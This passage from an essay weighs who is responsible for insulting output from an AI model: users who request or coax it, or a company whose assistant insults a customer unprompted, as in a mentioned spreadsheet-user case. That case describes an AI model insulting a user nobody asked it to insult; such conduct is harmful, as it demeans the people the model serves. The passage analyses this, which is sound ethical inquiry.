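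Users bear most of the responsibility for hostile output they ask for. If a user has an assistant write a cruel message and sends it to a colleague, the user has insulted that colleague, even if insults require intention. A user who coaxes an assistant into insulting them has little reason to complain.

The hardest case is an insult that nobody asked for or intended, such as the reply to the spreadsheet user. If insults require intention, nobody insulted him, but the company may still have been negligent. If convention or effect is enough, the company insulted a customer through a service it runs, much as it would by sending a form letter with an offensive sentence that nobody had checked. A company that sends ten million replies a day can't predict which user its assistant will insult, but it can measure how often this happens, and it chose to offer the service at that rate.
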